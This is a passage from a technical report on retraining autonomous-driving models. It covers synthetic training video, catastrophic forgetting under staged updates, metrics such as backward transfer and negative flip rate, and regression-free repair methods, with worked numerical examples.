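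Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this on planners, the networks that choose a car's path, in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*. They used a separate set of 20,000 synthetic scenes to find the types of scene a planner handled poorly, selected similar scenes from a large synthetic pool, and measured the result on other benchmarks. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, a planner trained on real data scored 27.5. Adding 50,000 synthetic scenes picked evenly from the pool raised the score to 29.5, while adding 50,000 scenes selected to match the planner's weaknesses instead raised it to 32.4.

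Targeted selection can therefore help on scenes that weren't used to make the selection. However, much of that benchmark is synthetic, which may favour synthetic training data. On a benchmark of real scenes, the selected data raised the score only from 84.2 to 85.6, and Ruan and colleagues give no result for evenly picked data there. Their experiment also does not show how much of DriveDreamer-RSI's gain would remain.

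### Labels for objects that are not there

Style transfer can hide an object whose label remains, and a generator can fail to draw the object at all. Yao and colleagues measured this second failure in a version of their system where the agent planned all its edits at once and got no feedback. In 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions (9.4 percent), the system accepted the result although nothing in the target area had changed. In one case, the label marked a pedestrian on an empty piece of road. Training on such labels teaches the detector to report objects that are not there.

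Feedback helps the agent correct failed edits. In round 1 of the normal system, the agent retried 431 of 520 failed insertions, usually on the other side of the road. But the check for changed pixels cannot distinguish a motorcycle from a smudge, and refitting the box corrects the label only in the first frame. In the generated video, the motorcycle may fade or drift out of its box a second later.

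*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generates driving video in different weather and uses a vision-language model to check each clip as a whole for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults. The pipeline discards the flagged clips, which make up 3 percent of the total. The check covers realism but does not compare each object with its label, so a clip with an extra, unlabeled pedestrian could pass. A detector trained on that clip would then learn to ignore a person.

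Another way to look for such errors is to run a trained detector on generated scenes. Zeng and colleagues recreated the nuScenes validation set with their generator and kept the original labels. The detector's mAP was 36.1 on the real images and 24.4 on the generated ones. The gap reflects both misplaced objects and objects that merely look unusual, so it does not measure the rate of label errors.

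### What the generator has not seen

Generators are useful for conditions that are rare in a detector's training set but common elsewhere. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* tested its generated rain on a lane-detection network trained on 2,000 real clips. On rainy test clips, the network's F1 score was 45.8 percent without extra data, 48.3 percent with rain and other effects added by ordinary image software, and 50.6 percent with generated weather. For this task, generated weather helped more than the kind of software alteration AugMix uses.

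Stranger scenes are harder to generate. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, used a language model to add rare events to descriptions of nuScenes scenes, then gave the descriptions to Veo 3, Google's general-purpose video generator. One description put a truck with a mattress in front of the car. When Veo 3 also received the original first frame, which had no truck, the truck appeared on the left and overtook the car. In another scene, a pedestrian came from the front instead of the side. The language model also tended to drop or merge ordinary traffic, and the average number of moving objects listed per scene fell from 6.4 to 2.7. Hubert and colleagues did not train a detector on the videos.

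M4World needed a few real clips to draw the tree-hauling truck reliably. Its developers also describe a method that needs no real clips, in which an image editor adds the truck to the first frame and the generator continues from there. They show examples but did not train a detector on them. The truck might look convincing but move incorrectly, since the editor and generator may never have seen how branches move behind a real one.

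DriveDreamer-RSI is also limited to discovering weaknesses that the validation labels reveal. If no validation scene contains a walking frame, or if the labels cannot distinguish one, the system will never select walking frames as a target. A monitor in a vehicle could find the first example, which people could then label and add to the scenes used for choosing targets.

### How much synthetic video to add

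No single share of synthetic data works in every case. When Zeng and colleagues increased the number of edited scenes from 7 to 14 and then 35, the mAP after standard training fell from 40.7 to 40.4 and then 39.7, and it also fell after double and triple training. They suspect that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. Varying the weather and lighting helped more than adding scenes, as adding rainy and night-time versions of the original 420 frames raised the mAP to 41.2.

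Other systems have benefited from much larger shares of synthetic data. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20 percent synthetic data raised mAP by 2.1 percent overall and by 4.0 percent for motorcycles, which have few real examples. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* tested one synthetic clip for every two real ones, and equal numbers of each. On a large set of NVIDIA's recordings, one of its detection scores rose from 30.7 without synthetic clips to 32.0 with the smaller share and 32.8 with the larger. On Waymo's data, the same score rose from 44.6 to 45.9 with the smaller share but fell to 43.9 with the larger.

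The best share also depends on how much real data the developers have. In the lane-marking experiments on foggy clips, synthetic data improved the F1 score by 9.4 percent with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4 percent with 20,000.

Developers therefore have to find the right share of generated data by experiment. They can train the detector with several shares, compare the results on a tuning set, and test the best one on separate data. The comparison must also control for the amount of training. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) does this in two experiments. The first keeps the total number of frames fixed and gradually replaces real frames with generated copies of the same scenes. Performance declined as more real frames were replaced, but a detector trained only on the copies still reached 90 percent of the mAP achieved with real data. The second adds the copies to the full real dataset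 and halves the number of epochs, so that the detector processes about as many frames as before. The mAP rose from 37.59 to 38.60, a modest gain that extra training cannot explain.

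## Updating a deployed driving model in stages, and what it forgets

DriveDreamer-RSI trains its detector in every round on the full real dataset and all the synthetic video made so far. A fleet operator cannot always do that, because the data keeps growing and some of it may no longer be available. The alternative is incremental retraining, also called continual learning. Much of the research on it tries to limit how much each training stage degrades skills the model learned earlier.

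*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test on driving models. It tests planners, which use the objects a perception model has already detected to plan the car's path, so its results apply to perception only by analogy. It is still useful here because it compares every updated model with the deployed one.

### Five defences against forgetting

Each defence puts back some substitute for the old loss O(w), which fine-tuning on the new loss N(w) leaves out.

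Replay keeps a small memory of old examples. If M(w) is the average loss on them, training minimises

N(w) + αM(w)

where α sets how much the memory counts. In the earlier example with a single weight, O was (w − 1)² and N was (w − 3)². If the memory represents the old data perfectly and α is 0.25, the best weight is 2.6. The old loss is then 2.56, compared with 4 after fine-tuning on the new data alone.

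A real memory is an imperfect sample, and the choice of examples matters. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021), describes one method that replays the stored examples the new training disturbs most. Another stores a hidden layer's activations instead of the images, which saves space but requires the layers below to stay almost unchanged. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) fill one part of the memory with examples that differ as much as possible from one another and the other at random. In their tests on predicting the paths of road users, this reduced forgetting by 22.71 percent on average.

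Selecting replay images at random is a particular problem for corner cases. Suppose an earlier update taught a detector to recognise something that appears in one image out of 10,000. A random memory of 512 images has only about a 5 percent chance of containing an example, and without one, the next update could undo the repair. Developers would have to reserve space in the memory for images from past repairs.

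Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no images. After training on the old data, it estimates an importance F_i for each weight, based on how strongly small changes to that weight affect the network's predictions. The next update minimises

N(w) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where w_i* is the old value of weight i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 2 by one unit costs 1, and moving a weight of importance 0.01 by the same amount costs 0.005. Training therefore makes most of its changes where they do little harm. In the one-weight example, an importance of 2 makes the penalty identical to the old loss, and EWC finds the same compromise as joint training, w = 2. The old loss of a large network has a far more complicated shape, so the penalty is accurate only near the old weights. Shaheen and colleagues also note that the penalties build up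 over several updates until the network can hardly learn anything new.

Distillation uses the old model as a teacher. Both models process the same new images, and training penalises differences between their outputs:

N(w) + β · average of |f_w(x) − f_old(x)|²

Here f_old is the frozen old model and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs no old images either, but it only preserves the model's behaviour on inputs like the new ones. For example, a batch of night-time images will do little to protect what the model learned about snow. In a repair, the old model is also wrong about the objects that the update is meant to fix, so developers have to leave its outputs for those objects out of the comparison.

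The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while an adapter with A of size 1,000 × 8 and B of size 8 × 1,000 contains 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is active, it changes the output for old and new inputs alike, so the model can still forget even though W is frozen.

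Gradient projection restricts the direction of each training step. A layer multiplies its input x by W, and a step of size η along the gradient G changes the output by −ηGx. If Gx is zero for the old inputs, their outputs stay the same. Developers therefore collect the main directions of the old inputs as the columns of a matrix U and replace G with

G − GUUᵀ

Suppose a layer has one output, all old inputs point along (1, 0), and the gradient is (3, 4). Projection turns the gradient into (0, 4). After one update with learning rate η, an old input such as (2, 0) gives the same output as before, while the output for a new input (1, 1) changes by −4η instead of −7η. The network still learns from the new input, but more slowly. If the new input also pointed along (1, 0), this layer could not learn from it.

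### Seven updates to two planners

Li and colleagues treated trained versions of two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as the deployed checkpoints. They sorted 413,939 training examples from real driving logs into seven groups by scenario type and trained on one group after another. They tried four methods: fine-tuning all the weights, training only adapters, adapters with replay, and adapters with gradient projection. The adapters were 1.6 percent the size of PlanTF and 0.6 percent the size of Diffusion Planner. Replay stored 512 random examples from each completed group and gave them a weight of 0.25.

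For each planner and method, they made one main run, a repeat with a different random seed, and a run with the groups in reverse order. This gave 24 runs, which they call the core suite. They tested the planners in 20-second simulations, 56 of which came from the seven groups. In each simulation, the car followed the planner's plan while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The closed-loop score summarises how well the car drove and has a maximum of 1.

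| Update method | PlanTF, main run | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, main run | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed checkpoint) | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters alone | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

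Full fine-tuning halved PlanTF's score in the main run. Replay prevented most of that loss but still left PlanTF below the deployed version. For Diffusion Planner, adapters alone scored even lower than full fine-tuning, but adding replay or gradient projection kept the score at about its original level.

One group, labelled "stationary", caused most of Diffusion Planner's collapse. The labels are a poor guide to content, since in five of the seven groups fewer than 5 percent of the training examples are of the named type. In the main run this group came last and cut the score with adapters alone by 0.468. In reverse order it came first and did similar damage, but the later updates repaired most of it. A developer who ran the updates in reverse order and tested only the final version would conclude that replay hardly matters. In practice, the order depends on when failures occur on the road,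 and a company may have to release a version straight after the harmful update.

Replay and projection could not help when the "stationary" group came first, because both began with the second update. Li and colleagues stored no examples from the deployed planners' original training data. A manufacturer that still has that data could store examples from it before the first update, which might protect the deployed skills better than these experiments suggest.

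### A forgetting score of zero for a worse model

Researchers usually measure forgetting by backward transfer. Let Q(i, j) be the score on group j after update i, with Q(0, j) as the score of the deployed checkpoint. After n updates, backward transfer is

[Q(n, 1) − Q(1, 1) + … + Q(n, n−1) − Q(n−1, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Backward transfer compares the model's final score on each earlier group with its score just after learning that group. A negative value means that later updates made the model worse on earlier groups.

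Backward transfer leaves out any loss that occurs while the model is learning a group, because the formula never uses Q(0, j), the deployed model's score on group j. For example, suppose the deployed model scores 0.8 on each of two groups. The first update lowers the score on group 1 to 0.7, where it stays, and the second lowers the score on group 2 to 0.7. Backward transfer is Q(2, 1) − Q(1, 1) = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, which suggests no forgetting, even though the updated model scores 0.1 lower on both groups than the model it is meant to replace. The same problem arises if Q is a detector's mAP.

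PlanTF behaved almost exactly like this. Over its 12 runs, its score on a group just after training on that group averaged 0.130 below the deployed checkpoint's. Backward transfer was −0.007, too small to distinguish from zero, and the final score was 0.135 below the deployed checkpoint's. In the main run, 44 to 93 percent of the drop in score up to that point, depending on the method, came from the first update, even though PlanTF's original training had already covered that type of scenario.

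Training rewards a planner for matching the recorded driver's path, and PlanTF often got better at this while driving worse in simulation on the group it was trained on. With replay in the main run, its average distance from the recorded path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Once the simulated car departs slightly from the recording, it meets situations that the recording does not contain, where a closer match to the recorded path does not guarantee better driving. Of the 12 updated PlanTF models, 6 were closer to the recorded path than the deployed model, but all 12 had lower driving scores in simulation.

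Li and colleagues also kept an eighth group, high-speed driving, out of all the updates. With replay, Diffusion Planner's error on this group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although replay had preserved its driving score on the other groups. Part of the rise may be because the deployed version used weights averaged over its training and the updated versions did not. Backward transfer does not measure this change, because it covers only groups that the model trained on.

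### Why no update beat the deployed planner

No method measurably improved on the deployed checkpoint in the core suite. Diffusion Planner's final scores of 0.828 and 0.832 in the main run are slightly higher than the deployed checkpoint's 0.823, but the 95 percent intervals for both differences extend well below zero. With only 56 scenarios, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 or more for Diffusion Planner and 0.17 or more for PlanTF, so it may have missed small gains. Li and colleagues therefore tested the final models from the main runs on 630 scenarios, but did not compute intervals. All eight models scored below their deployed checkpoints. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with gradient projection, compared with 0.851 for the deployed version.

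They also trained each planner on all seven groups mixed together. PlanTF with full fine-tuning then scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 after training in stages, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Training in stages therefore accounts for much of the drop in scores. But the mixed training did not beat the deployed planners either, so training in stages does not explain why the planners failed to improve.

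A likely reason is that the models had little to learn from the new data. The groups were ordinary driving logs sorted by type, not cases selected because the deployed planner had failed on them. A repair loop collects such failures, so it has more room to improve the planner. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm updating can do than of its benefit. It also used only one training recipe, and a smaller learning rate or fewer passes through the data might have done less harm.

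### Object detectors that learn new classes

Perception researchers have tested forgetting more often, though seldom against a deployed version. *CLAD* (2022), by Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, introduced an early benchmark for classification and detection in road scenes. The benchmark uses SODA10M, a set of images recorded by vehicles in four cities. *AR-TTA* (2023) describes the classification task, in which a model learns to recognise six classes of cropped objects from a chronological stream of images. The stream alternates between day and night, so the lighting and the mix of road users change over time.

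*Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* compared several defences against forgetting on this classification task. Combining defences reduced forgetting more than replay alone, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify the extra computation, so simple replay was the best choice when energy use was considered.

*CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, detecting objects in three dimensions from lidar. On nuScenes, its detector first learned cars, trailers and construction vehicles, then buses, trucks and pedestrians, and finally motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. At each stage, the training labels covered only the new classes, even when the scenes also contained old ones.

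Missing labels make forgetting worse in a detector than in a classifier, because training treats an unlabelled car as background. The same can happen in a repair when annotators label the walking frame that caused the failure but not the familiar vehicles around it.

To prevent this, Khan and colleagues run the previous detector on each new scene. They keep its detections of old classes that have a confidence score above 0.40, discard any that overlap heavily with a new label, and use the rest as extra labels. They also use distillation, which trains the updated model to match the previous detector's scores for the old classes. For each possible object, they take each model's scores before conversion to probabilities, subtract that model's average, and penalise any difference between the results. If the previous detector's scores are 5, 2 and −1, subtracting their average leaves 3, 0 and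 −3. An updated model with scores of 7, 4 and 1 gets no penalty, because subtracting its average leaves the same three values.

The table gives the mAP on the three original classes after each stage, and on all ten classes at the end.

| Method | Original classes, stage 1 | Original classes, stage 2 | Original classes, stage 3 | All ten classes, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46.28 | 8.18 | 0.00 | 16.97 |
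| Old network frozen, new output layer | 46.28 | 46.09 | 15.49 | 5.22 |
| Khan and colleagues' method | 46.28 | 45.88 | 43.88 | 55.45 |
| Joint training with all labels | – | 50.07 | 50.53 | 62.39 |

Plain fine-tuning made the detector forget the original classes completely, and by the end it had also lost buses, trucks and pedestrians. Freezing the network preserved the original classes at the second stage but left it almost unable to learn new ones. Its average precision for pedestrians was 0.8, compared with 82.2 for the full method. At the third stage the frozen network also lost old classes, which Khan and colleagues do not explain. False detections from the new output layers may have displaced the correct ones.

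Most of the benefit came from the extra labels. With them, overall mAP after the second stage on nuScenes was 57.60 without distillation and 57.35 with it. On KITTI, a smaller driving dataset, distillation raised the overall score from 47.60 to 49.03. But the full method still lost about 13 points on KITTI's original classes, so the near-perfect retention on nuScenes does not extend to every dataset.

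The experiment favours the method because the same scenes could appear at every stage, which gave the previous detector plenty of cars to label. A batch of failures from a fleet might contain few examples of some old classes, and the method would then do little to stop the detector forgetting them. The extra labels also repeat the old detector's mistakes. If it misses a pedestrian behind a parked van, and nobody labels that pedestrian by hand, the updated detector learns to miss the pedestrian too.

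Like the earlier COCO experiments, this one adds classes, which most repairs do not. Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RICO* that many tests of incremental learning are too simple, and they offer a benchmark with fixed classes and changing conditions.

### Rare objects that a driving model stops mentioning

Some recent driving systems start from a vision-language model, which has learned from a wide range of images and text. Developers hope it will recognise unusual objects that driving datasets lack. But they then fine-tune it on driving data, which can destroy the knowledge they chose it for. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that knowledge survives.

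They collected about 200,000 driving scenes and gave each a rarity score. If n of N images contain an object, its rarity is roughly log(N/n), so an object found in one image out of 10,000 counts twice as much as one found in one out of 100. They added up the scores for each scene, adjusted for the number of objects, and checked the rarest scenes by hand to obtain a test set of 1,000 images. Each model had to name the noteworthy objects in these images. Another language model gave 1 point for an object that the answer clearly identified, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a missing one. The retention rate is the fine-tuned model's average score divided by the original model's.

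The table gives the results for Qwen2.5VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, after training on the driving scenes outside the test set. The last column gives its score on questions about traffic and driving decisions.

| Version | Rare objects named (%) | Retention rate (%) | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6 | 22.3 |
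| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0 | 41.0 |

Full fine-tuning made the model better at traffic questions but much worse at naming rare objects. LoRA caused just as much forgetting, even though it left every original weight unchanged, and made the model worse at traffic questions than the original. Similarly, Diffusion Planner collapsed when Li and colleagues trained only its adapters.

Mao and colleagues' remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, has two parts. One chooses a few learned vectors that match the question and places them before it, like an automatically written instruction. The other contains several LoRA modules and a small network that chooses among them based on the question and features of the scene, such as visibility and traffic. The LoRA modules alone had a retention rate of 74.4 percent, and adding the learned vectors raised it to 79.0 percent. The adapter gave the best score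 on traffic questions, but the model still named fewer rare objects than before any driving training.

The test may exaggerate how much the models forgot, because it counts the objects that a model mentions without being asked about them. Driving datasets often train models to give short answers about the nearest car or traffic light, so a model might still recognise the goose at the roadside but leave it out. Asking about each object directly would show whether the model has forgotten it or is just not mentioning it. Either way, the omission matters if the rest of the system relies on the model's description.

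### R2SE: training on the hardest cases

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on failures, as the repair loop does, affects other cases. Its method, R2SE, works on end-to-end models, in which a single system turns camera images into a planned path. These models include perception, but the paper's scores measure driving.

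R2SE proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the trained model on its training recordings and selects the hardest 1 percent, judged mainly by the quality of the planned path, with some weight on perception errors and uncertainty.
2. It freezes the model and trains several LoRA adapters by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and efficient paths. The training mixes the hard cases with other recordings and keeps part of the original objective of imitating human drivers.
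3. In use, it measures how much the adapters disagree and compares this with their disagreement on the hard training cases. Depending on the result, it uses either the average of the adapters or the original model.

The paper is unclear about the last step, choosing between the adapters and the original model. According to its formula, the system uses the adapters when they disagree strongly, as on hard cases, and the original model when they disagree little. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues describe the original model as a fallback when the adapters are uncertain, which would be nearly the opposite rule.

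R2SE was tested on 12,146 real driving scenarios using PDMS, a score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. The original model scored 87.0. Adapters trained without the imitation objective reached 87.9, and including that objective raised the score to 89.7. Switching between the adapters and the original model raised it to 91.6. The score rose by 41 points on the hard cases used for training, but by only 4.6 on new scenarios, so most of the improvement did not carry over to driving in general.

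When Liu and colleagues continued ordinary reinforcement learning on hard cases over several rounds, the general score fell by 3.1 to 7.3 points. R2SE made individual cases worse 41 percent less often than full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but it did not eliminate such losses. EWC kept more of the model's ordinary skills and reached a score of 88.6, but it left the largest number of hard cases unsolved, as one would expect from a penalty that discourages large changes.

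The losses are easier to see in a second test with 220 difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator. R2SE raised the overall success rate of a strong driving model from 67.3 to 69.5 percent. Emergency braking improved from 83.3 to 90.0 percent, but merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 percent. In another experiment, R2SE raised the VAD model's route completion from 58 to 85 percent in scenarios with aggressive drivers and accidents. But VAD also broke more traffic rules or hit more things, and its driving score fell from 44.0 to 41.2, a decline that route completion alone would not show.

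### When to retrain on all the data

Joint training did better than updating in stages in most of these comparisons. It is the safer choice when the developers still have the old data, can wait for the result, and expect the update to affect many skills at once. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, joint training scored 7 mAP points higher than their best staged method. The advantage was largest for some of the newest classes, such as bicycles, where joint training scored 51.5 and the staged method scored 36.3. Protecting old skills had evidently made it harder for the staged method to learn new ones.

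The amount of data processed in training depends mainly on how often developers update the model. Suppose new data arrives in batches of equal size, and each staged update trains only on the newest batch. Seven updates then process seven batches in total. If the developers instead retrain on all batches so far each time, they process 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. With weekly updates for a year, the totals are 52 and 1,378. If the original dataset is as large as 100 batches and every retraining includes it, the second total rises to 6,578, about 127 times the staged total. Replay adds much less, increasing the number of examples processed by 19 percent in Li and colleagues' main runs.

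Retraining also requires consistent labels. If the developers add a "walking frame" class, older images may contain walking frames that annotators labelled as bicycles or did not label at all. Joint training on the old and new images would then give the detector contradictory labels for the same kind of object. Someone has to search the old images and correct their labels, perhaps with the help of a detector that has already learned the new class.

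For an urgent fault, a company could release a small update with replay and later replace it with a model retrained on all the data. Staged updates are also the only option when the company can't use the original data, either because a supplier has kept it or because privacy rules required its deletion. Distillation or EWC can then preserve some of the model's earlier performance, though EWC needs importance values computed while the data was still available.

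A fully retrained model needs the same comparison with the deployed checkpoint as any other update. Li and colleagues trained two PlanTF models by the same method and in the same order but with different random seeds, and in 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios one passed and the other failed. A retrained model can therefore do better on average and still fail in scenarios that the old one passed reliably.

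## Repairing a company's car-image classifier without causing new errors

Some customers will not accept an update that causes new errors, even if it is better on average. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe this problem at Fujitsu in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. Many customers are not IT experts and may expect repairs to work as they do in ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix one fault without affecting the rest. The team tried to meet this expectation for a network that was intended for security applications and sorts images of cars into seven classes.

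They distinguish two standards for an update. The weaker one requires that overall accuracy not fall. The stricter one also requires the updated classifier to get right every image of the kind under repair that the old classifier got right.

### The negative flip rate

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over N test images as

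NFR = (number of images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 images from 90 to 92 percent, or from 9,000 correct answers to 9,200. It could have corrected 200 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 300 new ones, a negative flip rate of 3 percent. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between corrections and negative flips.

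Flips occur even when the new model is no better than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2 percent.

### How NeuRecover chooses and changes weights

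Fujitsu's repair method, *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022), changes only a small set of weights that seem to be responsible for the failures, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network. It finds this set by comparing the finished network with a version saved earlier in training. It first selects weights that changed a lot between the two versions and strongly affect the images that the earlier version classified correctly and the final one got wrong. It then leaves out any that also strongly affect the images whose classification improved.

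Nobody had recorded the training history of the car classifier, so Nakagawa and colleagues used a simpler version, NeuRecoverLite. It compares images the finished network gets wrong with images it gets right, and measures each weight's influence on each group in two ways:

- The backward impact is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, or how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly.
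- The forward impact is the signal passing through the connection. If a neuron's output is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the forward impact is 1.

For each group, the method lists the weights with the largest impacts of each kind and keeps those on both lists. It then selects the weights it kept for the failures but not for the successes. For example, if it keeps weights 1, 2 and 4 for the failures and weights 2 and 5 for the successes, it selects weights 1 and 4.

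It then looks for better values by particle swarm optimisation. Each "particle" is one complete set of candidate values for the selected weights. In every round, a particle moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any particle has found. If x is its position and v its velocity, the update is

new v = χ[v + r₁(own best − x) + r₂(group best − x)]

new x = x + new v

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers and χ keeps the steps from growing too large. Take a single weight with x = 0.2 and v = 0.1, an own best of 0.3 and a group best of 0.6. If χ is 0.7, r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0.5, the new velocity is 0.28 and the weight moves to 0.48. In NeuRecoverLite, half of the particles start from the original weights, which makes new errors less likely.

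The search ranks candidates mainly by

(failures fixed / failures tested) + α(successes kept / successes tested)

with further terms for the loss. A large α is supposed to protect correct answers, but the balance also depends on the sizes of the two groups. With α = 6, 50 failures and 500 successes, each fixed failure adds 0.02 and each new error costs only 0.012. A candidate that fixes ten images and breaks five scores 6.14, ahead of one that fixes two and breaks none, at 6.04. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore added an optional rule that gives any candidate with even one new error a score of zero.

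In its original tests on traffic signs, small photographs and clothing, NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many new errors as Arachne, an earlier search method that chose weights based only on their effect on failures. When the repair targeted specific types of failure, fewer than 2 percent of the results were new errors, often a tenth of the rate after retraining.

### Fewer new errors, fewer repairs

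The team divided Fujitsu's 10,186 car images into training, validation, repair and test sets. The classifier had 27 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The team tried to repair its errors on two kinds of image, those of partly hidden cars and those of cars seen from the front or back. In a third experiment, they made front and back views rare in the training data and common in the repair data, to imitate a change in what the camera records after deployment. They tried 66 combinations of settings by hand and ran each one ten times.

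| Repair target | Overall accuracy preserved | All correct answers on the target images preserved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No | New errors remained |
| Front and back views | Yes | Yes | Small gain in accuracy |
| Front and back views after the simulated change | Yes | Yes | Even smaller gain |

Raising α led to fewer new errors but also fewer repairs. When the team allowed no new errors on the training or test images, very few repairs were left, "e.g., 0 or 1". Some settings barely changed the weights, which avoids new errors but repairs nothing. The paper shows the other counts only in charts.

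The stricter standard covers only the kind of image under repair, so a model that meets it may still make new errors on other images. The team also adjusted the settings by hand to avoid new errors and reported the cases with the fewest new errors on the test set. Because there were 66 combinations to choose from, some of the favourable results may be due to luck. Testing on a fresh set of images would give a fairer estimate.

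Errors on partly hidden cars were harder to repair, probably because an obstacle can be any size and cover any part of a car. Nakagawa and colleagues also warn that the search favours easy repairs because every corrected image counts equally. It could fix many similar, simpler failures and leave a rare one unfixed.

New errors unexpectedly increased when the team doubled the number of successes checked during the search from 500 to 1,000. The team suggests this happened because each new error then counts half as much in the score. That explanation seems incomplete, because a candidate that misclassifies 1 percent of all successes would misclassify about five images in the smaller sample and ten in the larger one, so its total penalty would be about the same.

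The experiment covers only image classification, but Aisin's *Our paper was presented at the 32nd IEEE International Conference* describes a later search-based repair for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel.

### Training the new model to keep old successes

Developers who retrain the whole network can instead change the training to cause fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues first tried giving extra weight to the training images that the old model classified correctly. On ImageNet, this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44 to 5.72 percent. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, it raised the rate from 7.77 to 11.07 percent.

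Their better method, focal distillation, gives the distillation penalty more weight on images that the old model got right. For each image, the penalty is

(a + b·c) · |z_new − z_old|² / 2

where z_new and z_old are the two models' logits and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With their preferred values, a = 1 and b = 5, matching the old model counts six times as much where it was right. Leaving out the images it got wrong (a = 0, b = 1) worked poorly, with a negative flip rate of 5.25 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images.

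Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, work on the weights after training. They fine-tune the old model on the old and new data together, then average the two versions:

w = αw_old + (1 − α)w_new

A weight of 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one becomes 2.5 if α is 0.25. Developers can try many values of α without retraining, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single model. However, the new model must be trained starting from the old one's weights. When Schumann and colleagues started from the original pretrained model instead, the averaged models had low accuracy. They tested only text classifiers, so it is not yet clear whether the method helps with camera images.

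Margin-preserving training is for updates that add classes. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and new classes tend to shrink it. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the logits of the new classes during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose an image of an old class gets a logit of 5 for that class and 4 for a new one. With a bonus of 1.5, the new class temporarily leads by 0.5, so training pushes the correct logit further above the new one. The bonus alone makes the model worse at the new classes, so they also use focal distillation from two teachers, the old model and a reference model trained on all classes. Training the reference model takes extra compute.

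The table compares each method with ordinary training. The share of corrected failures equals the change in accuracy plus the negative flip rate, so it can be calculated from the published figures.

| Method and test | Negative flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Old failures corrected (% of all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, ImageNet, same network design | 6.44 → 2.35 | 69.7 → 69.5 | 6.4 → 2.1 |
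| Focal distillation, ImageNet, larger network and more data | 3.56 → 2.44 | 76.2 → 72.1 | 15.1 → 10.2 |
| Weight interpolation, requests to a voice assistant | 3.3 → 1.4 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 4.9 → 3.0 |
| Weight interpolation, questions from bank customers | 3.0 → 0.8 | 86.2 → 85.5 | 6.4 → 3.5 |
| Margin-preserving training, ImageNet, original 500 classes | 9.15 → 6.09 | 71.6 → 75.3 | 6.3 → 7.0 |

Focal distillation and weight interpolation made fewer new errors but also corrected fewer old ones. A small drop in accuracy can hide these lost corrections, just as a gain can hide new errors. In the first row, accuracy hardly changed, but two thirds of the corrections disappeared. The second row is worse for a developer whose new model is much better than the old one, because matching the old model lowered accuracy by 4.1 points to avoid 1.1 points of negative flips.

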